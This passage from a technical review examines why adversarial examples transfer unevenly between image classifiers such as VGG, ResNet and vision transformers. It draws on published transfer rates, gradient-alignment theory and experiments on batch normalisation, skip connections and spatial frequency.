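| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 63.4 | 56.5 | 55.8 | 63.4 |
| VGG-19 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 57.2 | 64.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 84.0 | 50.5 | 46.3 | 46.3 |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2 | 39.8 | 45.5 | 78.9 | 43.8 | 46.2 |
| CaffeNet | 39.9 | 39.9 | 48.0 | 47.7 | 93.3 | 74.0 |
| VGG-F | 42.1 | 42.1 | 47.4 | 48.4 | 71.8 | 93.7 |

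VGG-F is an eight-layer network that resembles AlexNet more than VGG-16. Each row shows how well one network's pattern works on the others, and each column shows how easily other networks' patterns fool one target. On the diagonal, the source and target are the same network, so those figures are white-box success rates. Excluding the diagonal, VGG-16's row averages 62% and ResNet-152's averages 47%. VGG-16's average is still 60% when its close relative VGG-19 is also excluded.

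The matrix is not symmetric. VGG-16's pattern changes 63.4% of ResNet-152's labels, while ResNet-152's pattern changes only 47.0% of VGG-16's. The two linear classifiers from the first section show how this can happen. Classifier A's score is 3x₁ + 4x₂, classifier B's is 5x₁ + 1, and the input is (1, 1). With an ℓ∞ budget of 1.3, the best attack on A lowers both inputs by 1.3, which makes both scores negative and fools both classifiers. The best attack on B lowers only x₁, because B ignores x₂. This fools B, but A's score stays positive at 3.1.

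Each row of the matrix is based on a single pattern. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got quite different patterns for GoogLeNet when they shuffled the training images, and the matrix does not show how much transfer rates vary between such patterns. However, the rows for VGG-16 and VGG-19 are similar, which makes it less likely that VGG's lead is due to chance.

### VGG as a source among 18 networks

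Su and colleagues tested each network's adversarial examples on the other 17, for a total of 306 ordered pairs. Examples from VGG-16 and VGG-19 transferred best in both targeted and untargeted tests, while those from most other networks mainly fooled members of the same family. Under untargeted I-FGSM, transfer rates between different depths of ResNet, DenseNet or VGG were close to 100%, but rates to other families could be much lower. VGG-16's examples also fooled Inception-v2 far more often than Inception-v2's fooled VGG-16. Su and colleagues suggest that an attacker could identify an unknown network's family by testing which family's examples fool it most often.

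The rates close to 100% come from a very large budget of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 of 255 brightness steps. That is more than ten times the average distance that Su and colleagues' formula gives for VGG-16. Budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 gave lower rates, but VGG's examples still transferred very well, and transfer was still easier between models of the same family. Targeted transfer was much rarer than untargeted transfer, even though it counted as a success whenever the chosen label was among the target model's top five predictions.

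Differences in image size complicate comparisons between some pairs of models. Resizing an adversarial image greatly reduced its effect, so Su and colleagues cropped images that were too large for the target and added a white border to those that were too small. When a 224-pixel image from VGG-16 goes to Inception-v3, which takes 299 pixels, the border fills 44% of the picture and could cause errors even without an attack. The border cannot explain VGG's lead over MobileNet-1.0-224, whose images get the same one, but the two directions of such a pair are tested differently because one adds a border and the other crops the image.

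### The same comparison with matched training

Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, trained their own ResNets, VGGs, a DenseNet and a wide ResNet, and averaged the results over five random starts. They attacked with 40 PGD steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, adversarial examples made on VGGs fooled ResNets more often than the reverse. On ImageNet, they found this difference only "to certain extent", and transfer was much lower overall.

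They also trained ten copies each of several networks, changing only the random start. On CIFAR-10, PGD examples transferred between copies 89.9% of the time for ResNet-18, 83.0% for VGG-11 with batch normalisation and 58.6% for VGG-11 without it. So even networks with the same architecture can differ considerably in which examples fool them.

The choice of attack mattered more than the random start. These are the results for the ten copies of ResNet-18.

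| Attack | Average ℓ2 length | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, confidence 0 | 0.18 | 3.9% |
| DeepFool | 0.41 | 5.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner, confidence 30 | 0.99 | 82.9% |
| PGD | 1.41 | 89.9% |

The confidence setting is the margin by which the wrong class must lead. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack with a confidence of 0 stop just beyond the source model's decision boundary, so a target model whose boundary is slightly further away still gives the right label. These attacks are therefore useful for measuring distance to the boundary but transfer poorly. Su and colleagues found that the Carlini–Wagner attack transferred worst and FGSM best.

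Attack settings can also make transfer look asymmetric. Ravikumar and colleagues trained copies of VGG-11 with two optimisers, SGD and Adam. With the confidence set to 30, Carlini–Wagner examples transferred from SGD copies to Adam copies 86.2% of the time, but only 5.4% in the other direction. The confidence setting fixes the margin in the scores, not the size of the perturbation, and perturbations made on the SGD copies were about three times as long. With PGD, which gives every source the same perturbation budget, the rates were closer, at 77.5% from SGD to Adam and 64.5% from Adam to SGD.

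### Transfer from ResNet-50 in 2026

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, review more than 100 transfer attacks and compare them under common settings. The table shows untargeted results for 1,000 images, with ResNet-50 as the source and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both take ten steps, but MI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step also depends on a running total of earlier gradients. OPS combines gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed versions of the image.

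| Target | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the source) | 49.2% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% | 57.9% | 98.8% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2% | 33.6% | 53.4% | 98.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% | 37.4% | 98.7% |
| Swin | 19.4% | 15.7% | 28.1% | 96.3% |
| PiT (a transformer) | 14.1% | 11.7% | 22.5% | 95.3% |
| ViT | 11.9% | 7.5% | 14.5% | 90.6% |
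| Adversarially trained network | 40.0% | 39.7% | 40.6% | 60.9% |

Among networks with standard training, adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 fool the other convolutional networks more often than the transformers under all four attacks, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the attack. The transfer rate to VGG-16 is 43 percentage points higher than to ViT under MI-FGSM but only 8 points higher under OPS. A low transfer rate under one attack therefore doesn't show that a target is safe from others.

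More attack steps do not always improve transfer. I-FGSM examples made on ResNet-50 fool that model almost every time but transfer worse than single-step FGSM examples, and Su and colleagues also found that I-FGSM transferred better with fewer steps. With momentum, ten steps transfer better than one. FGSM examples made on ResNet-50 fool VGG-16 more often than they fool ResNet-50 itself, so the highest figure in a row of a transfer matrix is not always on the diagonal.

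A budget of 16/255 is large enough for people to notice. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) asked eight people whether single images were original or modified. The participants judged 81% of the images made with GI-FGSM, a relative of MI-FGSM, to be modified, compared with 8.5% of unaltered images.

Targeted transfer, where the attack must produce a chosen label, is still much harder. BSR, an attack that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image while computing gradients, has an untargeted success rate of 96.8% on VGG-16 and 54.3% on ViT. Its targeted rates are 27.2% and 4.4%, even with 300 steps instead of ten. L2T, which learns which image transformations to combine, reaches targeted rates of 80.5% and 41.5%.

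Rounding can matter too, because some studies test images with fractional pixel values that an ordinary image file cannot store. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the images as files before testing them on the target, as a real attacker would usually have to.

### Errors that the attack did not cause

Wang and colleagues count every image that the target misclassifies as a successful attack, including any that it would have misclassified without the attack. This probably explains most of the success rate against the adversarially trained network, which stays near 40% under FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM although these attacks' success rates differ greatly on other targets. In the targeted tests, where ordinary errors rarely produce the chosen label, BSR never succeeded against this network and L2T succeeded 0.2% of the time.

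Su and colleagues excluded images that the source misclassified, but not those that only the target misclassified. NASNet is 82.7% accurate and the smallest MobileNet 41.5%, so even before any attack, the MobileNet must misclassify about half or more of the images that NASNet classifies correctly. These errors raise the transfer rates measured for weak targets, but they do not explain why VGG did better than other sources on the same targets.

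Ravikumar and colleagues avoid this problem by using only images that both networks classify correctly. They then divide the number of examples that transfer by the number that fooled the source, and this rate can hide a weak attack. For VGG-11 trained with Adam, PGD fooled the source on about 3,300 of 8,300 images, and about 1,700 of those examples transferred. The transfer rate is therefore 52%, but only about 20% of all the attacked images produced an example that transferred.

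Ordinary errors may account for much of the transfer reported in one study of medical images. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) tested four convolutional networks and three transformers on images of tissue, skin, eyes and chests. Transfer rates ranged from 72.0% to 82.4% between different convolutional networks and from 91.1% to 93.4% between transformers. Curl and colleagues conclude that transformers have more similar weaknesses. They did not test transfer between convolutional networks and transformers.

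However, they used ImageNet weights without training the networks on medical images. Three of their four image sets have five, seven and nine classes, so random guessing would be wrong 80% to 89% of the time. The average rate for convolutional networks also stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% as the budget rose from 2/255 to 32/255. Among these networks, the rate depended almost entirely on the target. It was 72.0% to 73.5% for ResNet-50 and 81.2% to 82.4% for Inception-v3, whichever network was the source. Errors on unaltered images would produce the same pattern, so these results are weak evidence about transfer.

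### Good sources and fragile targets

Even without ordinary errors, a high transfer rate can mean that the source makes effective examples, that the target is easy to fool, or both. The universal perturbation results can roughly separate these effects for VGG-16 and ResNet-152, because both networks were tested as source and target with the same three others: VGG-F, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet. Perturbations made on VGG-16 fool these three networks 58.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.7% for those made on ResNet-152, a difference of 10.9 points. Perturbations made on the three networks fool ResNet-152 47.0% of the time on average and VGG-16 40.4%, a difference of 6.6 points. The two differences add up to 17.5 points, close to the 16.4-point gap between transfer from VGG-16 to ResNet-152 and transfer in the other direction. On this estimate, more than a third of the gap comes from ResNet-152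 being easier to fool.

Ravikumar and colleagues also found ResNets to be the easiest targets and advised defenders to avoid them. But in the 2026 benchmark, VGG-16 is the easier target. Ten of the attacks are designed for transformers and make their examples on a ViT or a similar network, and all ten fool VGG-16 more often than ResNet-50. A likely reason is that the ResNet weights have changed. Wang and colleagues note that newer ResNet weights in torchvision, trained with stronger data augmentation, are more robust, and recommend them.

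How the source network was trained also affects transfer. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) generated adversarial examples on four small networks, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version, and tested them on eight larger networks. The table gives the larger networks' average accuracy on these examples, so lower figures mean stronger transfer.

| Source | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
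|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarial training made the sources more effective against both kinds of target, especially other adversarially trained networks. Even with standard training, examples transferred well between closely related designs, such as DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201, which agrees with what Su and colleagues found within families.

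Shaar and colleagues ran eight attacks from VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 to test whether VGG is still the better source. These are five of the attacks.

| Attack | ResNet-152 to VGG-16 | VGG-16 to ResNet-152 | ResNet-152 to ViT | VGG-16 to ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GI-FGSM | 77.7% | 47.3% | 27.7% | 16.7% |
| P2FA | 98.4% | 70.5% | 57.7% | 15.2% |
| ILPD | 87.3% | 83.3% | 55.0% | 32.9% |
| DiffAttack | 56.4% | 57.7% | 43.1% | 38.8% |
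| LTA | 90.0% | 99.0% | 81.7% | 93.7% |

P2FA and ILPD work on activations inside the source network, and DiffAttack uses an image generator. Shaar and colleagues' own attack, LTA, alters a compressed code of the image instead of its pixels. It penalises changes above the 16/255 budget but does not forbid them. With ResNet-50 as the source, its images had an average signal-to-noise ratio of 22.3 decibels. An image within the budget cannot fall below 24.0, so LTA must have exceeded the budget on at least some images. Its rates are therefore not directly comparable with those of attacks that stay within the budget.

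Adversarial examples made on ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 more often than VGG-16's examples fooled ResNet-152 under six of the eight attacks, which is the opposite of the older results. If Shaar and colleagues used the newer ResNet weights, part of the change may be because ResNet-152 became harder to fool. Su and colleagues had also noted that the architecture family whose examples transfer best can vary with the attack.

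Comparing VGG-16 and ResNet-152 as sources on the same target controls for how easily that target is fooled. Under seven of the eight attacks, VGG-16's examples fooled MobileNet-v2, a small convolutional network, more often than ResNet-152's did. But they fooled ViT, a transformer, less often than ResNet-152's under seven of the eight.

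## Why transfer is uneven

Adversarial examples made on VGG-16 fool ResNet-152 more often than the reverse in some studies and less often in others. Examples made on one family of convolutional networks usually fool other convolutional families more often than they fool transformers. The simplest explanation for such differences involves only the gradients of the source and target networks at the original image.

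### Gradient size and alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, treat the target's loss as linear near the image. Let g be the gradient of the source's loss with respect to the pixel values, and h the gradient of the target's loss. An ℓ2 attack with budget ε raises the source's loss most by moving the image straight along g, so the perturbation is

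r = ε · g / ‖g‖₂.

The same perturbation raises the target's loss by about r · h, which equals

ε · ‖h‖₂ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who had the target's own gradient could raise its loss by ε‖h‖₂. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box effect that survives the transfer.

Suppose network J has a gradient norm of 2, network K has a gradient norm of 5, the cosine between their gradients is 0.3 and ε is 1. A perturbation computed on J raises K's loss by 1 × 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, and one computed on K raises J's loss by 1 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The cosine is the same in both directions, so the difference comes from the target's gradient norm. The source's gradient norm has no effect because the attack uses only the gradient's direction.

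A perturbation can raise the target's loss without changing its label. By the margin-and-gradient estimate, the label changes when ε cos θ exceeds the target's distance to the decision boundary. The two linear classifiers from the first section have weights (3, 4) for A and (5, 0) for B, so the cosine between them is 0.6. The ℓ2 distance to the boundary is 1.4 for A and 1.2 for B. The length of a perturbation made on A must exceed 1.2 / 0.6 = 2.0 to fool B, while one made on B must exceed 1.4 / 0.6 ≈ 2.3 to fool A.

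Most transfer studies limit the ℓ∞ norm instead, and the alignment can then differ between the two directions of transfer, as the earlier ℓ∞ example with A and B showed. The attack made on A lowers B's score by 5ε, which is the full white-box effect on B. The attack made on B lowers A's score by 3ε out of a possible 7ε, or 43% of the white-box effect on A.

This asymmetry may help explain the older results for VGG. In the universal perturbation experiments, ResNet-152's greater vulnerability accounted for little more than a third of the gap between the two directions of transfer. Cosine similarity cannot account for the rest because it is the same in both directions, but ℓ∞ alignment could. However, those experiments used a single perturbation for all images, not a gradient step on each one.

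Like the margin-and-gradient estimate, the formula is less reliable where the gradient changes. If the loss has a curvature of at most σ, the estimate can be wrong by up to σε²/2. A curvature of 1.2 would be enough to cancel the smaller increase above, 0.6.

### Experiments on small classifiers

Demontis and colleagues tested their account on much smaller models than VGG. One task was to tell handwritten eights from nines. The researchers trained the source and target models on separate sets of 5,900 digits and repeated each experiment ten times. They used linear classifiers, support vector machines (which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples), small neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees). They trained a simple and a complex version of each, usually by changing the penalty on large weights.

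Transfer attacks came closer to matching white-box attacks when the gradients of the two classifiers had a higher cosine similarity, as the formula implies. Simple versions were also better sources on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the usual source data. The main findings held in a second task, detecting malicious Android apps.

To explain why simple sources did better, Demontis and colleagues retrained each source on ten different training sets and measured how much its loss varied at the same point. Attacks transferred worse from sources whose loss varied more. An attack on such a source may reach a point where the loss is high only because of that source's particular training data.

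The researchers deliberately varied complexity, so the evidence about it comes from an intervention. The evidence about the cosine is correlational, because they measured the angle between gradients but did not vary it while keeping the networks otherwise the same.

Gradient size is a poor guide to vulnerability when comparing different kinds of classifier. Demontis and colleagues found that within each kind, the version with larger gradients was easier to fool, but a complex logistic classifier had the largest gradients overall and was not the most vulnerable. They therefore warn against comparing gradient sizes across learning methods. So a larger gradient in a ResNet than in a VGG would not by itself show that the ResNet is easier to fool.

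Attacks can transfer even to a target that has no gradient, which the linear formula cannot describe. One decision tree labelled a digit "eight" if a certain pixel value exceeded 0.002 and "nine" otherwise. An attack made on another classifier raised that value from 0 to 0.028, which changed the tree's label from "nine" to "eight".

### Shared features and the position of VGG

The formula does not explain why separately trained networks have similar gradients. Ilyas and colleagues propose that networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses one of these features in the source also reverses it in the target.

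They tested this idea with the relabelled images from their earlier experiment, in which only a standard ResNet-50's non-robust features point to the correct class. They trained five architectures on these images and measured each one's accuracy on ordinary test images. They also measured how often ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a standard network of each architecture. The architectures that learned more from the relabelled images were also easier to fool. VGG came last, and Nakano pointed out how far behind the others it was.

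The result is a correlation across only five architectures. VGG's low accuracy could also mean that it has trouble learning from faint patterns of any kind, since a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation learned nothing from similar images. Nakkiran's work provides some further support for the shared-feature account. Nakkiran designed adversarial examples not to transfer, and a new network could not learn to classify from them, as the account predicts. This does not show that every perturbation that transfers relies on a shared feature.

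If VGG learns fewer of ResNet-50's non-robust features, that would explain why ResNet-50's examples seldom fool it. It is less obvious why VGG's own examples transferred so well in the older studies. Perhaps VGG relies mostly on features that many networks use, while other networks also rely on features of their own.

An invented case shows how this could work. Suppose VGG's gradient points along a direction that every network uses, while ResNet's and DenseNet's gradients are each an equal mix of that common direction and a direction unique to that network. All three directions are perpendicular to each other. Let the ℓ2 distance to the boundary be 1 for ResNet and DenseNet and 1.6 for VGG, which matches the ratio that the older comparisons found between VGG and ResNet.

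| Source | Target | Cosine | Length needed to fool the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | ResNet or DenseNet | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| ResNet | DenseNet | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| ResNet | VGG | 0.71 | 2.3 |

VGG is the best source because its whole perturbation lies in directions that affect the other networks. It is also the hardest target because its decision boundary is further from the input. The two findings are therefore compatible, but this does not establish that real VGGs work this way.

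### Sources with and without batch normalisation

Benz and colleagues suggest that robust features transfer better than non-robust ones. They had concluded that batch normalisation makes networks rely more on non-robust features, so networks without it should be better sources of transferable adversarial examples. The table shows how often I-FGSM examples from their ImageNet networks fooled three targets from other families, with the mean in the last column.

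| Source | Batch normalisation | DenseNet-121 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | Yes | 49.5% | 58.8% | 20.1% | 42.8% |
| VGG-19 | No | 65.7% | 77.6% | 32.1% | 58.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 80.1% | 73.4% | 34.2% | 62.6% |
| ResNet-50 | No | 94.3% | 94.4% | 72.1% | 86.9% |

Removing batch normalisation raised the mean transfer rate by 16 points for VGG-19 and 24 points for ResNet-50. The average rate also rose for both sources under three other attacks. But batch normalisation does not explain why the older ImageNet studies found VGG to be the better source, because here ResNet-50 with batch normalisation was still a slightly better source than VGG-19 without it.

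On CIFAR-10, batch normalisation could explain almost all of VGG's advantage. Adversarial examples from a VGG-16 without batch normalisation succeeded 87.0% of the time on average against five targets outside the VGG family, compared with 71.0% for examples from a ResNet-18 with it. When both sources had batch normalisation, the rates were 72.8% for VGG-16 and 71.0% for ResNet-18. When neither had it, they were 87.0% and 87.6%.

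Ravikumar and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred less often between copies of VGG-11 without batch normalisation than between copies with it. This seems to contradict Benz and colleagues' results, but the targets in Ravikumar's test also lacked the layer, which probably made them harder to fool. Benz and colleagues changed only the source, so their results are better evidence about what makes a good source.

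Benz and colleagues also generated adversarial examples using a ResNet-18 at different stages of its training. Transfer rose sharply over the first passes through the data and then gradually declined. The decline fits their explanation, because they had found that networks learn robust features first.

Removing batch normalisation and stopping training early are direct interventions, but they do not isolate robust features as the cause of better transfer. Both also make the gradient's direction more stable near the image, so an attack on such a source model may transfer better just because its steps depend less on small irregularities in the loss.

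### Adversarially trained sources

Adversarial training changes a network's features more directly. Awad and colleagues found that attacks transferred better from adversarially trained sources than from standard ones, whether the target had standard or adversarial training. This held within and between convolutional networks and transformers, with a small exception among transformers. When source and target were both adversarially trained, the target's accuracy fell to 9.0% if both were convolutional networks and 12.0% if both were transformers.

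Awad and colleagues attribute this to the parts of an image that the networks use. They mapped the pixels that most influenced how a DenseNet-121 classified a photograph of an ostrich. The map highlighted the head, body and legs after adversarial training, but the texture of the feathers and patches of background after standard training. If adversarially trained networks all rely on the same body parts, a perturbation that disrupts those parts should fool many of these networks. But the maps only illustrate this idea, because the researchers did not change the features and measure transfer again.

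In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) got a different result for standard targets. They evaluated nine attacks on 181 networks, including defended networks from RobustBench, most of which use adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, standard sources lowered the accuracy of standard targets by 49.2 points more than the best defended source did. On ImageNet the difference was 25.1 points. Defended sources worked better only against defended targets, by at least 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on ImageNet. The defended source's level of robustness made little difference.

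The training budgets may explain the disagreement. Awad and colleagues trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and attacked with 16/255, so their source models were only slightly robust relative to the attack's strength. Fenaux and colleagues attacked with smaller budgets, the ones RobustBench uses to test its networks.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, varied the budget used to adversarially train source models. On CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training with a small ℓ2 budget improved transfer to standard targets, but transfer worsened as the budget grew further.

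Zhang and colleagues attribute this rise and fall to two opposing changes. As the training budget grew, the source's loss became smoother, meaning that its gradient changed less around an image, which helps transfer. But the source's gradients also became less similar to those of standard targets, which hurts transfer. This complicates Demontis and colleagues' advice to prefer simple, heavily regularised sources, because the gradients of a very smooth source can still point in the wrong direction for the target.

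Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gradients became less similar because adversarial training teaches the source from images unlike those the target learned from. They tested this with four other methods that alter the training data, including Mixup. All four made the gradients less similar and transfer worse, generally more so when the alteration was stronger. The researchers also penalised steep or rapidly changing gradients without altering the data, which made the sources smoother. The best sources came from training that improved both smoothness and gradient similarity. Although these experiments changed the training directly, no method changed smoothness or gradient similarity while keeping the other exactly the same.

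Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, reach a similar conclusion by proving a bound on how badly an adversarial example can fail on unseen target models. The bound depends on how well the example works on the source models, how quickly that success fades when the example is changed slightly, and how much the targets differ from the sources. This difference is hard to measure in practice because the attacker does not know the target.

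These results support only part of the proposed answer for VGG. Networks with somewhat more robust features can be better sources for standard targets, but the most robust networks are not. VGG without batch normalisation might have this intermediate level of robustness. To check this, researchers would need to measure its smoothness, its gradient similarity to other networks and its transfer rates.

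### Skip connections and short paths

ResNets raise a separate question, because their gradients reach the image by several routes. If the layers in two successive blocks have derivatives a and b, treated here as single numbers, the gradient contains the factor

(1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab.

The 1 comes from the path along both skip connections. The terms a and b each come from a path through the layers of one block, and ab comes from the path through the layers of both blocks. In a plain stack like VGG, only ab would remain.

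Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) asked in *Skip Connections Matter* which of these paths carry the part of the gradient that transfers. When they left out the gradient through the layers of a ResNet-18's last two blocks, the attack's success rate against a VGG-19 rose from 52.5% to 62.1%. They then gave the skip paths more weight throughout several networks and tested the resulting adversarial examples on Inception-v3.

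| Source | Ordinary gradient | More weight on skip paths |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 23.2% | 28.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 24.4% | 43.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.8% | 36.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 26.6% | 44.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 30.7% | 57.4% |
| DenseNet-201 | 36.0% | 65.5% |

The standard deviations over five runs were below one point, so chance does not explain the gains. The source's weights were the same in both columns, and only the attack's gradient differed. The gains therefore show that the gradient along the skip paths matches other networks better than the full gradient does.

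Wu and colleagues also conclude that examples transfer better from networks with more skip connections. The evidence for this is much weaker, because the networks with more skip connections were also deeper. With the ordinary gradient, ResNet-50 did slightly worse than ResNet-18, and ResNet-101 was almost level with ResNet-50. The researchers did not compare a ResNet with the same network trained without skip connections, so the experiment does not show that adding them improves transfer.

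A later extension suggests that the effect does not require skip connections. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, also tested Inception-v3, whose blocks contain parallel branches of different lengths but no skip connections. When they gave the shorter branches more weight, PGD's success against VGG-16 rose from 29.7% to 45.4%. For the transformer ViT-B, more weight on the skip paths raised success against VGG-16 from 16.3% to 21.0%. These networks all have both shorter and longer paths.

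In the extension, success against ResNet-152 rose from 54.5% to 99.98% with ResNet-50 as the source. That is hard to believe, because it looks more like a white-box result than transfer between two networks. The gains on the other targets were much smaller. Success on VGG-16, for example, rose from 45.0% to 58.7%. The conclusion does not depend on the ResNet-152 figure.

It is still unclear why short paths transfer better. Wang and colleagues prove that some reweighting improves the attack's direction, but only for a single residual block with two inputs and under strict conditions on its derivatives. They also found that transfer gets worse if the attack uses only the skip connections, since too little information about the image remains. Reweighting may work partly by reducing irregularities that build up along long paths, which would make it another form of smoothing.

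VGG has a single path from its output to its input, so an attack has no shorter one to favour. The experiments explain how ResNet's adversarial examples can transfer better than its ordinary gradient suggests. They also explain why the choice of attack can change which of the two networks is the better source, but not why VGG's examples transfer well.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

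One explanation for the gap between convolutional networks and transformers concerns spatial frequency. Low frequencies in an image are gradual changes such as broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies are fine detail. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed all frequencies above a cutoff from natural and adversarial images, then raised the cutoff step by step.

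With only the lowest frequencies present, convolutional networks classified natural and adversarial CIFAR-10 images about equally well. As higher frequencies were restored, accuracy on adversarial images rose to around 40% and then fell to zero, while accuracy on natural images kept rising. The damage therefore came mainly from middle and high frequencies. For transformers, the two accuracies already differed by 10 to 20 points at low frequencies, so more of the damage came from low and middle frequencies. The same difference between convolutional networks and transformers appeared on two other image sets and under four attacks.

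A perturbation that works through fine detail should have less effect on a network that is more sensitive to broad patterns. This would help to explain why adversarial examples made for convolutional networks often fail on transformers. By filtering images, Chen and colleagues showed which frequencies matter to each family. The link to transfer is still an inference, because they tested how filtering changed attacks on a network, not how well examples transferred from one family to the other. A direct test would compare how well low-frequency and high-frequency perturbations transfer between the families.

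Frequency probably does not explain the differences between VGG and ResNet. Chen and colleagues included VGG-16 and ResNet-18 among their convolutional networks, and both followed the same general pattern.

The families of the source and target models also don't determine how well an example will transfer. In Wang and colleagues' tests, PGD examples made on ViT-B fooled VGG-16 16.3% of the time, almost as often as they fooled ConViT-B (17.1%), another transformer. They fooled Visformer-S only 7.3% of the time, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its design, which replaces some transformer parts with convolutions and batch normalisation. But examples made on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, fooled Visformer-S only 8.8% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the transformer TNT-S, so Visformer-S may simply be harder to fool, whatever the source.
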